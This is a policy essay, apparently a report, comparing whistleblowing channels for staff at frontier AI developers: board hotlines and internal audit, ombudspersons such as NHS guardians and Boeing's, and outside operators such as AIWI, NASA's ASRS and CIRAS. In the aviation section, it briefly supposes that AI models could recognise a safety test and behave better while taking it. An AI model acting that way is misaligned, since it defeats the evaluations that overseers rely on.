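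Norman and colleagues also compared anonymous allegations made through an internal channel with anonymous allegations made on social media. Directors found a first allegation equally credible either way. But when further allegations supported it, its credibility and the resources for investigating it rose more if the allegations had come through the internal channel. A second engineer who backs up the first could therefore matter a lot, if the channel's owner notices that both reports are about the same test. An owner who sees each report only as a line in a quarterly summary could easily miss the connection.

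Directors' lack of time and technical knowledge is a harder problem than their attitude to anonymous reports. A board may meet only a few times a year, and a developer can finish testing a model and release it between two meetings. Few directors could read an evaluation log and tell whether the testers had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities. Directors would also receive many reports unrelated to models, such as complaints about bullying or expenses, so someone would have to sort the reports. If that person works for management, executives regain some of the control over information that the hotline took from them.

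### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the company through a nonprofit and had full legal authority to dismiss him. This is the best-known case of an AI developer's directors acting on concerns from inside the company, and it involved no formal channel for raising them.

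Much of the information came from two executives: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In May 2026, Reuters reported Sutskever's testimony that he had considered moving against Altman for at least a year and had long discussed it with Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls talking to the independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Either D'Angelo or all three then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. On the first page of the resulting document, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

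Some of the complaints concerned safety procedures. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so directors could hardly know how well they worked. Fortune (2024) published her account with OpenAI's reply, which cited an outside review's conclusion that the board had not based its decision on worries about product safety or security. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati has since testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that this was untrue.

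Murati and Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. A jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of these conversations is right.

Altman's dismissal lasted four days. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), a Chinese business magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, describes how staff signed an open letter demanding his return. Murati, who had told the board about problems with Altman's management, signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed. The board took Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left.

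A formal channel might have helped the directors in two ways. First, it might have let ordinary engineers reach them. The directors learned what they did because a senior executive sat on the board with them, and an ordinary engineer had no such access. Second, it might have given them findings from a neutral investigator. When employees and investors demanded an explanation, the directors had mainly evidence gathered by one party to the dispute, and the outside review began only after they had lost. With a channel and an investigator, they might have looked into particular incidents much earlier. For instance, a director could have tested Murati's story about the safety board by asking the legal team what it had said.

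The episode also weakens the main argument for the board. Directors had the authority to overrule the chief executive, but they couldn't enforce their decision once employees and investors took his side. Delaying a release for two weeks would be much less likely to provoke a revolt than firing a popular chief executive. But directors who know what happened to their predecessors may still hesitate to order a delay, particularly if the chief executive says it will let a competitor take the market.

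### An investigator for the board

Supporters of board ownership can answer many of these objections by proposing that directors have their own staff. Schuett proposes an internal audit function, a permanent team that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, on whether the company's risk management works. Banks and other large companies commonly have one. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have one, although Nasdaq does not.

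Internal audit is the third line in the Three Lines Model, a common way to organize risk management. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks day to day. Risk and compliance staff support and challenge them. Internal auditors do neither job and tell the board how far it can trust everyone else's reports. At an AI developer, a risk executive might report that a model had passed its biological-risk test, and the head of audit might tell the directors that the test measured the danger poorly.

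Schuett suggests that the internal audit team could also act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Staff would have more reason to trust it than a department that answers to executives. Because auditors are employees, they could also handle sensitive information without sending it outside the company. They could take a case to the board and advise the whistleblower on what else to do. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

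Judging by public information, no frontier developer seemed to have such a function when he wrote. Building one would be difficult because few people know both auditing and AI. He recommends hiring auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's subject. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors. Directors can reduce that danger by controlling the head of audit's appointment, pay and dismissal. But the auditors would still eat lunch with the people they audit and might hope for a job on one of their teams.

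Auditors can also doubt anonymous reports. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) gave 79 heads and deputy heads of internal audit an anonymous or signed report of financial misconduct. The auditors found the anonymous version significantly less credible. *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) describes the same tendency among investigators in an online experiment.

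Guthrie and colleagues also varied the cause of the misconduct. In some versions, the wrongdoers had exploited serious weaknesses in the company's controls, which would reflect badly on the auditors. Participants found these allegations less credible but gave them more resources, much as the directors did in the later experiments. The finding is relevant to a developer whose auditors have approved a testing process, because a report showing that the process was flawed would reflect badly on those auditors.

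Doubts about anonymous reports should matter less for many concerns about models. If an unnamed employee says that an executive made a threat in private, the investigator has to decide whether to believe the employee. But if the employee says that testers gave a model only five attempts at each question, the investigator can count the attempts in the log.

Slowness is a more serious weakness. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in how OpenAI assessed the risks of GPT-4, which it released in 2023 after six months of safety work. He thinks fixing them could have taken weeks or months more, a delay he considers good for society and possibly for the company. But a report made shortly before a release needs an answer in days, and a thorough audit takes longer.

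### The invented case with a board-run hotline

The evaluator with twelve days left would gain little from a hotline that copied only what section 301 requires, because her complaint isn't about accounting. Even if the committee accepted safety reports, it would have no deadline for reading hers, and its next meeting might fall after the release.

Suppose instead that the chair of the board's safety committee and the head of internal audit both receive every report about a forthcoming release within a day. By the third day, an auditor with access to the test logs could confirm that the testers gave the model few attempts and no software tools. The logs would show this no matter who had reported the problem, so the person who reported it could stay anonymous without weakening her case much. On the fourth day, the chair could convene the committee and ask the executive why the test was good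 enough.

The directors would have to decide whether to delay the release for a better test, but not judge for themselves how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the auditor recommended a delay and the executive opposed it, the directors could ask an outside biologist for a quick opinion, or order the new test and move the release date. They might still side with the executive, since the cost of a delay is easier to put into dollars than the danger. But people who had not already approved the release would have considered her argument before it happened, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's design guarantees.

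If the directors had no investigator of their own, the chair, who has another job and no access to the logs, would probably forward the report to the chief executive and ask for an explanation. The chief executive would then pass it to the executive who approved the release, with enough detail about the test to suggest who had complained.

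## The case for an ombudsperson

A hotline, whether run by managers or directors, starts with a report, and many people who have doubts about a model aren't ready to file one. They may first want to know whether their doubts are reasonable, and what would happen to them if they put those doubts in writing. They can ask an ombudsperson in confidence without starting a case.

### Different jobs with the same name

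Companies use the title "ombudsperson" for quite different jobs. An organisational ombuds (the profession's shortened term) hears concerns off the record, explains the options and, with permission, may take the matter to someone who can act on it, but does not investigate. An investigating ombuds can look into complaints, request documents and reach findings. The best-known examples are public officials, such as Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments and the health service in England. A company could give an employee similar powers over its own files. In Germany especially, an "ombudsperson" is often an outside lawyer whom the company pays to receive reports and pass them on, which is a form of outside operation.

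This confusion also exists in the AI industry. In its Winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute scored companies on an "Ombudsperson Channel", which it defined as a channel run by an outsourced provider. OpenAI and Meta got full marks, but their staff may still have no one to confide in off the record.

An organisational ombuds differs most from the other possible owners and can own only part of a channel. The ombuds receives concerns and helps sort them, but someone else has to investigate and decide.

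### The profession's rules

The International Ombuds Association, a professional body for organisational ombuds, bases its standards on independence, impartiality, confidentiality and informality. It overhauled the standards in 2022 and in June 2026 asked members for a last round of comments on some clarifications, according to its *Clarifications to the IOA SOPs and Code of Ethics*. An earlier draft, *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community* (2026), shows the existing and proposed rules side by side, and the four principles are the same in both.

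Independence means the ombuds works outside the ordinary reporting lines, answers to the highest possible authority in the organisation, and controls the office's staff and budget. Impartiality means the ombuds has no stake in the outcome and takes nobody's side, so the ombuds does not act as an advocate for the employee.

Confidentiality rules bar the ombuds from revealing who came or what they said. The main exceptions are when the person agrees and when the ombuds sees an imminent risk of serious harm. The ombuds keeps no permanent records containing confidential information. Informality means that using the office is voluntary and the ombuds makes no business decisions, conducts no formal investigations and takes no part in disciplinary proceedings.

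Because an organisational ombuds works informally, they have no authority to receive notice of a problem on the company's behalf, which an employee could easily miss. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its managers learn in the course of their jobs. If an employee tells a manager about harassment, the company is "on notice", and a court may later ask why it did nothing. The International Ombudsman Association, as it was then called, stated in an older version of its standards: "Communications made to the ombudsman are not notice to the organization." The ombuds can explain where to give formal notice, but the employee has to give it.

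Without this rule, the ombuds could hardly keep concerns confidential, because the company would be responsible for acting on everything the office heard. But the rule also disadvantages the employee. A conversation with an ombuds probably isn't a disclosure to the company under California's SB 53, so it would not start the monthly updates or appear in the quarterly reports to directors. An employee who later suffers retaliation usually has to show that the company knew about the concern, and the conversation alone might not prove that. A large developer therefore needs a formal channel as well.

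### Talking before accusing anyone

The best argument for an ombuds is that people who are unsure can talk before they accuse anyone. Suppose an engineer notices that colleagues have marked several borderline answers on a deception test as passes. They may have cheated, or followed a marking guide that she hasn't read. A report to compliance would put the colleagues' names in a file. An ombuds could suggest that she ask for the guide first, which might settle the matter quickly. If it didn't, the ombuds could help her work out whether she was reporting a rule breach or a safety judgement, which at OpenAI determines whether she gets an investigation or a review.

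Some people will tell the whole story only to someone they trust to keep it private. In the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026), a guardian, who has a role similar to an ombudsperson's in England's health service, describes an ambulance worker who had told others only parts of an account of sexual assault. The worker told the guardian everything because the guardian was independent and would keep it confidential. The office had an incentive to pick a flattering example, but the account is easy to believe.

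An ombuds can also notice patterns. Five people from different teams might mention in the same month that managers have shortened their tests, without any of them thinking it worth reporting. The ombuds may be the only person who has heard all five. The Association's standards allow the ombuds to tell the organisation about emerging trends in a way that protects the people who described them.

Passing on a concern without revealing who raised it is harder at a frontier developer than at a large hospital. Perhaps six people work on a particular test, so a warning specific enough to be useful could identify the one who complained. The ombudsperson may have to choose between a vague warning about "testing time" and no warning at all.

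### The guardians in England's health service

The largest natural test of an ombuds-like role is in England's National Health Service (NHS). The Freedom to Speak Up Review of 2015 examined how the NHS treated staff who raised concerns, and NHS employers then began to appoint Freedom to Speak Up Guardians. A small national body, the National Guardian's Office, trained and supported them. The NHS's standard contract makes the role compulsory, and each employer chooses its guardian, usually from its staff but sometimes from a commercial provider.

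Guardians are more active than the Association's rules allow an ombuds to be. They log each case, press managers for a timely response and make sure the person who raised the concern hears back. But like an organisational ombuds, they normally leave the investigation to others. The network grew from about 200 guardians in 2017 to 1,519 in March 2026, serving 820 organisations.

The table gives figures for alternate years from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data* (2026). The last column covers only people who gave feedback, about 10,400 in 2025/26.

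| Year | Cases | Anonymous | About patient safety or quality | Perceived detriment | Would speak up again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | 17.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | No figure |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | 12.6% | 23.0% | 3.4% | 85.3% |
| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 10.4% | 18.8% | 4.2% | 85.3% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | 9.5% | 18.7% | 4.0% | 79.8% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | 12.4% | 17.5% | 2.9% | 75.9% |

People clearly use the guardians. Cases rose more than fivefold in eight years, peaked at 38,158 in 2024/25, and then levelled off. Some of the growth must come from more guardians working in more places, and the rise could reflect more problems at work as well as greater trust in them.

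The low share of anonymous cases is more informative. About seven in eight people were willing to identify themselves to the guardian. This is encouraging for AI developers, because an employee who can't rely on anonymity may still be able to trust one person to be discreet.

"Perceived detriment" means that the person said they had suffered for speaking up. The share of cases involving it has nearly halved since 2017/18, but this is weak evidence that speaking up has become safer. The number of such cases has tripled to 1,104, and the figures may miss harm that comes months later, such as a lost promotion. They also leave out anyone too frightened to approach a guardian.

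Only about one case in six now concerns patient safety or quality. The number of these cases has nearly tripled, but complaints about colleagues' behaviour and staff wellbeing have grown much faster. An AI developer that opened a similar office to every kind of concern should expect most visitors to come about their managers, and the ombuds would have to recognise the rare visitor who is worried about a model.

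Specialists may also be slow to approach an ombudsperson. Doctors and dentists brought 6.9% of cases to guardians in 2025/26, while nurses and midwives brought 27.7%. Nurses far outnumber doctors, but the National Guardian's Office also says guardians have historically heard from too few medical staff. The Royal Wolverhampton hospital trust recruited 16 "champions" from clinical, administrative and facilities teams to direct colleagues to its guardians, and reports that its doctors now speak up more often. A developer could recruit a few respected researchers for the same role.

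Trust in employers has not grown with the caseload. In the NHS staff survey, the score for speaking up fell from 6.45 out of 10 in 2024 to 6.37 in 2025, its lowest in five years. In 2025, about 71% of staff felt safe raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice, but only 55.5% were confident that their organisation would address them. For concerns of any kind, 61.5% felt safe speaking up and 47.6% were confident of a response that addressed the concern. The office had already warned in its *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025) that confidence was falling.

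The guardians may not have caused this decline. The health service was under severe strain in those years, and almost every NHS trust has a guardian, so there is no good comparison group. Still, one would expect a gap between feeling safe and expecting action when an office can support people but can't make managers fix anything. Responses from people who used the guardians changed in a similar way. The share who said they would not speak up again has stayed around 3%, while the share who didn't know whether they would rose from 6.5% in 2019/20 to 14.3% in 2025/26.

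### What happened to the national office

In July 2025 a government-commissioned review of patient safety by Penny Dash recommended giving the national office's responsibilities to employers. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning, the review's reason was that employers had now established guardians, so "the distinct role of National Guardian is no longer required". The office closed on 30 June 2026. Its budget in its last year was about £1.6 million, very little for a body supporting 1,500 people, though employers, not the office, paid the guardians.

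The guardians remain, at least for 2026/27, under new arrangements set out in NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*. Employers must make sure their guardians have the right training. NHS England oversees the service, supports the guardians and collects the data. It has paused national data collection from family doctors' practices and independent providers for a year, and has ended the office's reviews of where speaking up was failing. The national counselling service for guardians ends in December 2026.

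Some people consulted about the plan worried that guardians would hesitate to seek confidential advice from a regulator. Health Service Journal (2026) reported that experts warned of a "chilling effect" on staff. It is too early to know whether they were right, but the closure means that a guardian in a dispute with an employer no longer has a separate national body to call. In the year to March 2026, the office took 184 support calls from guardians. More than a third were about the role itself, often because the guardian had too little time for it or too little support from senior leaders. An ombuds at an AI company would have no such body to call.

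### Boeing's ombudsperson

The settlement of the shareholders' lawsuit over the Boeing 737 MAX included money and a commitment by Boeing to run an ombudsperson programme for five years, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders. The programme serves the Boeing employees who inspect and approve work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Their position is close to that of a safety evaluator at an AI company, because their employer pays them to make judgements that can delay its products.

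Mike Fava became Boeing's first ombuds in June 2022. Ombuds Blog's *Boeing Names First Ombuds* (2022) reports that he followed the Association's standards and served more than 1,300 employees. He had worked for Boeing for over two decades, most recently as its chief lawyer in South Carolina.

An outside company regularly surveys these employees. The share who said they had experienced interference in the previous 12 months fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). About two-thirds of those invited responded, compared with the 30 to 40% that Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* gives as typical for this kind of survey.

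The ombudsperson may deserve some of the credit, but Boeing also moved these employees under engineering leaders with certification experience at the same time, so they no longer reported to the business units whose work they were checking. That change could easily have mattered more than having an ombudsperson.

In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that Boeing's reforms had not eliminated the risk to certification staff who raised safety concerns. Some described changes in their leaders' behaviour, or new assignments they hadn't asked for. Boeing employees more generally doubted that the company's Speak Up hotline was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The ombudsperson had been in place for less than two years, so it is too early to judge the office by these findings, but they suggest that adding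 an ombudsperson doesn't quickly make people feel safe.

Boeing (2026) still lists the ombudsperson as an extra channel. If Boeing's five-year commitment to the office began with Fava's appointment, it ends in 2027, and Boeing will then have to decide whether the office is worth keeping voluntarily.

### Power, pay and the courts

An organisational ombuds has no power to compel anyone, which is a fair objection to having one. The Association's standards provide for access to the people and information the role requires, but an executive can still refuse to reopen a decision. If the company let the ombuds investigate to remedy this, employees could no longer talk without consequences, because the ombuds might have to act on what they said and name them to the people under investigation. A company that wants both an ombuds and an investigator should probably appoint two people.

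A cheaper remedy is to give the ombudsperson direct access to directors. Boeing's ombudsperson reports twice a year to the board committee that oversees safety. That schedule is frequent enough for reporting trends in how managers treat people, but an AI developer may release several models in six months. Its ombudsperson would need to be able to call a director the same day a concern is raised.

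The employer also chooses and pays the ombuds. Fava may have been fair, but an engineer in a dispute with Boeing could reasonably hesitate to confide in a man who had recently been one of its lawyers. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022) said that the ombudsperson would report to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, and the FAA's panel found that the certification unit was part of that officer's organisation. A complaint about how the company ran the unit could therefore have been a complaint about the ombudsperson's boss.

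Better terms of employment would reduce this problem. Independent directors could appoint the ombuds for a single fixed term, set the pay in advance and keep the sole power to dismiss the ombuds. The company could also promise not to offer the ombuds another job afterwards. The chief executive would then have much less influence over the ombuds, although the ombuds would still not be independent of the company as a whole.

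Confidentiality in court is the least certain part of the arrangement. The standards require an ombuds to oppose disclosing what people said, but a judge need not agree. In 1997, in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas*, a US federal appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for conversations with a corporate ombudsman. In February 2026 the American Bar Association unanimously urged states to adopt a model law on ombuds practice, according to the International Ombuds Association, which had worked on it with the bar association for about ten years. Until a state passes such a law, employees there can't be sure a court would protect what they tell an ombuds. Destroying notes promptly limits what a court can obtain, but the ombuds could still be questioned about what they remember.

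The exception to confidentiality for imminent harm would be hard to apply at an AI developer. An engineer might tell the ombuds that a model due for release next week could help someone make a pathogen. Whether that is an imminent risk of serious harm depends on technical facts that the ombuds may not understand, and asking an expert could expose the engineer. The company should decide in advance how the exception applies to models and tell employees, so that they know the rule before they talk to the ombuds.

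Outsiders can't easily tell which frontier developers have considered appointing an ombudsperson. Anthropic has a route for informal questions that covers part of an ombudsperson's job, and a developer could have an ombudsperson it has mentioned only to its own staff.

### The evaluator's first conversation

Suppose the evaluator with twelve days left works for a company that has an organisational ombuds. She could see him on the first day without filing anything. He couldn't tell her whether the biological test was too weak, but he could ask her whether the executive knew how few attempts the testers had given the model. If she wasn't sure, he could offer to find out, but he would have to warn her that asking might identify her.

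The ombudsperson might already have heard from two other evaluators that launch dates had cut their testing short. He could then tell the chair of the board's safety committee that several people were worried about the time allowed for testing. Such a general warning might improve the next release, but it would be too vague to delay this one.

If the executive had known about the test's limits and approved the release anyway, the ombuds could do little more than explain the formal routes, and he would need to do that by the second or third day. The company would not be on notice until she used one of those routes, and a week spent arranging a friendly meeting would leave an investigator very little time.

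A guardian on the NHS model would log her concern, ask the executive for an answer before the release date and make sure she received it. The executive could still reply that the test was good enough. An ombuds with the power to investigate could check the test logs, as the board's auditor could. But she might not have gone to the ombuds on the first day if she had known that the conversation could start an investigation.

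## The case for an outside operator

An outside operator, such as a hotline vendor or a law firm, is not on the payroll of the company whose decisions an employee may want to question, while compliance officers, internal auditors and most ombudspersons are. Companies usually hire outside operators only to receive reports, but some outside bodies also judge concerns or press companies to answer them.

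### What a hotline vendor does

A typical vendor handles a report in five steps.

1. The employee fills in a web form or calls a telephone line. Both belong to the vendor, so the employee can use them from home without touching the company's network.
2. The system gives the employee a case number and a password. Anyone who loses them may have to start again, because the vendor has no other way to match an anonymous person to a case.
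3. The vendor removes identifying data, such as the caller's telephone number, the computer's internet address and sometimes the author's name stored inside an attached file.
4. The vendor sends the report to the recipient whom the company has chosen for that kind of concern.
5. The recipient writes questions in the system. The employee logs in, reads them and answers, and the two can go on like this for months without the recipient learning a name.

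The last step lets a developer send California's monthly updates to someone it can't identify, but it is slower than email. AIWI's expert-advice service, *Third Opinion*, uses similar software and stores no address to which it could send a notification, so AIWI asks people to log in every day or two after submitting a question.

The vendor usually has no say in what happens after a report is filed. Under Anthropic's December 2025 policy, staff could report through a vendor's software, but the reports still went to the officer who approves releases. Another company could buy the same software and send reports to the chair of its board's safety committee instead. An employee who hears that a hotline is "independent" should find out who reads the reports.

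A better contract could give the vendor a little more control without requiring it to know anything about AI. The form could ask who has already made a decision on the matter, and the vendor could then leave that person out when it passes on the report, even if the employee alleges no wrongdoing. The vendor could also send a copy of every report about model safety to a director and keep a dated record that the company can't delete.

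### Where anonymity fails

The software hides where a report came from, but the content may still point to one of the few people who worked on the test it describes. The writer may have complained about the same test in a meeting the week before. The company's systems may record who opened the test results, and colleagues may recognise a phrase the writer often uses.

To stay anonymous, AIWI advises its users to avoid work computers, connect from a public network they don't normally use, and have a language model on their own machine rewrite their question to remove their style. It also advises them to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague could guess who wrote the question. The first three precautions are easy to follow, but an evaluator with a specific complaint about a specific test may be unable to write a question that such a colleague couldn't trace to them.

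Two-way messages can further expose an anonymous reporter, because each useful answer shortens the list of people who could have written the report. For example, an investigator may ask in good faith which test run the reporter saw, and only one person may have seen that run.

CIRAS, a confidential reporting service for transport workers in Britain and Ireland, has a person edit each report to remove details that could identify the reporter. Its analysts know who the reporter is but don't tell the company. According to CIRAS's *Speak up safely*, they mention a location only if enough staff work there to hide the reporter. CIRAS's *In complete confidence* explains that if they can't separate the concern from the reporter's identity, they direct the reporter to other ways of pursuing it.

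Editing a report, like an ombudsperson's general warning, leaves the investigator less to check. A developer could make a specific report less risky by having someone examine several tests before every release. An inquiry into one test would then not reveal that anyone had complained about it.

### Lawyers as recipients

A company can hire an outside lawyer to do more than a vendor does. The lawyer can interview the person reporting, judge whether the facts suggest a breach, and write a summary that leaves out the reporter's name. The preamble to the EU Directive lists outside counsel among the third parties that may receive reports.

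A law firm hired to run the channel would still have the company as its client. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's revised policy to stop the company from claiming attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer out of court, over its discussions of reports. The same problem could arise with an outside firm. An employee who sued for retaliation might then be unable to obtain the notes showing what the company knew and when. The company could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance to disclose the report and the date it arrived, and by hiring a firm other than the one that defends it against its employees.

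AIWI advises staff to consult their own lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern. That lawyer would owe a duty to the employee, but couldn't look at the company's test logs or make anyone answer questions. Neither that lawyer nor the company's is likely to know whether a model test was demanding enough.

### Expert advice before a report

Third Opinion, which AIWI launched in December 2024, lets an employee who is worried about something at work ask independent experts whether the worry is reasonable, without telling them the facts. *Launching Third Opinion*, the post announcing the service, credits a former insider at a frontier developer with helping to design it.

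The employee writes a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify the employer. AIWI receives it through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and usually arranges an anonymous call to refine it. AIWI and the employee choose experts who have no meaningful tie to the employer, and the experts must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. AIWI passes on their answers and any follow-up questions. It deletes the exchange after 21 days of inactivity and promises never to act on a question without the employee's explicit consent.

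In AIWI's worked example, an employee, Tom, notices that his company does not publish its model evaluation results. He first asks whether it should. AIWI helps him ask instead when developers should publish and what leading developers have done. He gets answers in about three weeks and uses them to argue for a policy change with his team.

Third Opinion suits safety judgements well because experts can explain what a convincing test looks like, and the employee can compare that with the company's test. But the employee may get the comparison wrong, and nobody else sees both sides to correct the mistake. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it can find an expert or that the expert will be right. The company also learns nothing unless the employee speaks up, so Third Opinion helps people before they use a channel but can't replace one.

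The 13 current and former employees who signed the open letter of June 2024 asked companies to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" (quoted in AIWI's *AI Companies*). The transport industry has had organisations of roughly this kind for decades.

### NASA and the pilots

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation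 Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this accident.

The story is also the best argument for an outside operator that does more than pass messages to a client. Suppose an evaluator at one AI developer discovers that models can recognise a popular safety test and behave better while taking it. Other developers may be using the same test, but even a perfect internal channel would warn only the evaluator's own employer.

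The FAA, the US aviation regulator, funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA has run it since it opened in April 1976. Pilots are unlikely to describe their own mistakes to an agency that can suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA as recognising this.

The FAA also gives people a reason to report. It promises not to use their reports against them, although it can still act on a violation that it hears about from another source. In that case, under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it may record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person meets four conditions:

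- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent a report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Reporters put their names and contact details on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof that the reporter met the deadline, keeping no copy. Analysts may telephone the reporter before returning the strip. They then remove other identifying details from the report and eventually destroy the original. These protections do not cover reports of accidents or crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

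ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they see a continuing hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026 from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. This low rate may be reasonable, since many reports describe a slip that the crew had already corrected, and researchers can still look for patterns in them.

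NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), can't make anyone act on an alert. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reported in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there but did not analyse it sufficiently or act in time. ASRS was one of six reporting systems the investigators examined. The failure was in how the FAA used the information, and an AI developer could equally ignore a warning from a well-run outside operator.

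### What carries over from aviation

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, recommends following aviation's separation of airlines, regulators and accident investigators. It argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. A hotline vendor provides little of this separation, because the company that hires it still investigates itself.

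Some features of ASRS would work less well at AI developers. ASRS receives thousands of reports, which makes it hard to identify who sent any one of them, while a developer might receive a dozen safety reports in a year. NASA also can't contact a reporter after it has returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report, so a scheme that copied this step could not send the monthly updates that California requires.

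The immunity would also need to come from someone other than the regulator. Pilots' immunity protects them from the regulator, but an AI researcher mostly has reason to fear an employer. NASA also runs a scheme for US railways that is closer to what a developer would need. Rail workers who report a close call may be eligible for a waiver from both their company's discipline and the regulator's penalties, on terms that the railway, the regulator and labour representatives have agreed. A peer review team sees the report without the worker's name and can recommend that the company make changes.

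A developer could make a similar promise to staff who quickly report their own honest mistakes, such as accidentally training a model on the questions in a safety test. But this would do little for someone who had made no mistake and thought an executive's decision was wrong. That person needs protection from a grudge, which is harder to write into an agreement.

### A British scheme that passes on the answer

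CIRAS began in 1996 as a way for railway workers to report concerns in confidence, and it spread across Britain's railways after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the crash, supported the scheme but hoped that the industry's culture would eventually make it unnecessary (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017, *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting*). CIRAS now also covers buses, trams, ports and other transport.

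A worker contacts CIRAS online, by phone or through an app, and discusses the concern with an analyst. The analyst sends the company a report that does not identify the worker. The company investigates and replies, and CIRAS passes the reply to the worker. If the worker isn't satisfied, CIRAS can pass further questions between the worker and the company. Unlike ASRS, CIRAS keeps in touch with the worker until the company has answered.

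CIRAS is a not-for-profit subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, but has its own finances and operations. About 2,000 member organisations pay for it, and its advisory committee includes unions and independent experts as well as members, according to CIRAS's *About us*.

CIRAS's *What are people reporting* gives encouraging figures for the year to March 2024: companies took action after 73% of reports, and 95% of reporters said they would use the service again. CIRAS collected the data itself by phone, so some reporters may have answered more favourably out of politeness. "Action" could also mean anything from a redesigned track to a reminder on a noticeboard.

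Of the people who reported to CIRAS, 69% had already tried their company's internal channels. In CIRAS's *What our members think*, companies said in only a third of their feedback that a report had given them new information. Much of the service's value may therefore lie in getting companies to respond properly to concerns they had already heard. In AI safety disputes, too, a manager often already knows about the concern and has rejected it.

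CIRAS also works on a small scale. Its breakdown of reports by type of danger adds up to 220 for the year, few enough for analysts to talk to each reporter at length. An operator serving a handful of AI developers could probably do the same.

### Paying for independence

An outside vendor has a strong commercial reason to protect reporters' identities, because a single leaked name could drive away its other clients. But it has almost no commercial reason to make sure the company follows up on reports. The company pays the vendor, so executives who dislike being pressed for answers can hire a less persistent one, and no client is likely to leave because the vendor let it ignore a report.

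CIRAS reduces the problem by spreading its costs over so many members that it doesn't depend much on any one of them. There are too few frontier developers for that. If five of them split the costs equally, any one could cut the operator's income by a fifth by leaving. To reduce that risk, the developers could commit the money several years in advance, or a government could pay instead.

A publicly funded operator can run short of money even if the funder doesn't interfere with its work. In an old InvestigateWest article, the director of ASRS said its FAA funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports climbed. Staff read every report but fully processed only about one in five.

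### Access and secrecy

The transport schemes suggest that outsiders can be useful even though they can't open a developer's test logs and might not understand them. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, who can recognise a serious hazard from a written account. CIRAS leaves the investigating to the company. The operator of an AI scheme could recruit former evaluators, although their knowledge would quickly go out of date and some would still own shares in their old employers. AIWI offers in its *Contact Hub* to lend technical experts to whistleblower support groups that have none.

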